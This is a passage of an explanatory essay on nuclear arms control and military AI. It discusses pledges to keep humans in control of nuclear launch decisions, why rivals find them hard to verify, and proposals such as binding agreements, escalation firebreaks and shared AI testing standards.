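The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included an automatic penalty. Any party could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to continue relief. But sanctions depend on other states to enforce them, and an AI commitment might have to restrain a state that no others could control.

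### Human control of nuclear weapons

Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons address a narrower fear, that a machine might start a war by mistake. In Schelling's first model, even a small cut in the risk of mistaken attacks can prevent a deliberate war when that risk is just above the limit. But a pledge works this way only if each government believes the other has become less likely to attack by mistake.

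In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two statements cover four of the nine nuclear-armed states.

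These are political statements, not binding agreements. Perry World House notes that governments readily reject the idea of an algorithm that launches weapons on its own but have not formally committed to renouncing it. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the UN conference, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

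A rival could check very little of this. Arlen could invite Boria's officers to watch a launch exercise in which a human makes the decision, but Arlen could change the software the next day. Showing the real system would also reveal weaknesses that Boria could attack.

The promise to keep humans in control is vague. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that states have no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding each other to account. An officer who approves every recommendation from a machine is technically in control. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes, as a stricter minimum, that leaders know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to question it, and have the authority and time to ignore it.

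The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 shows why those conditions matter, because humans were in control throughout. In a nuclear crisis, a government could make a similar mistake without breaking its pledge.

Kimball proposes a binding agreement on human control and discusses automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would give officers more time to find a mistake. But a state would be reluctant to wait if it doubted that its weapons would survive an attack, so this measure depends on protected forces.

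American and Chinese experts proposed similar safeguards for other military AI in September 2026, as The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reports. Perry World House is fairly hopeful about such agreements. Armed forces adopt AI slowly, so rules made now could stay relevant for years. Companies have also published many of their testing standards, and an agreement could refer to these without exposing secret programmes. Shared standards would make it easier to compare the software's test results, but a rival still could not see how much an officer relied on it during a crisis.
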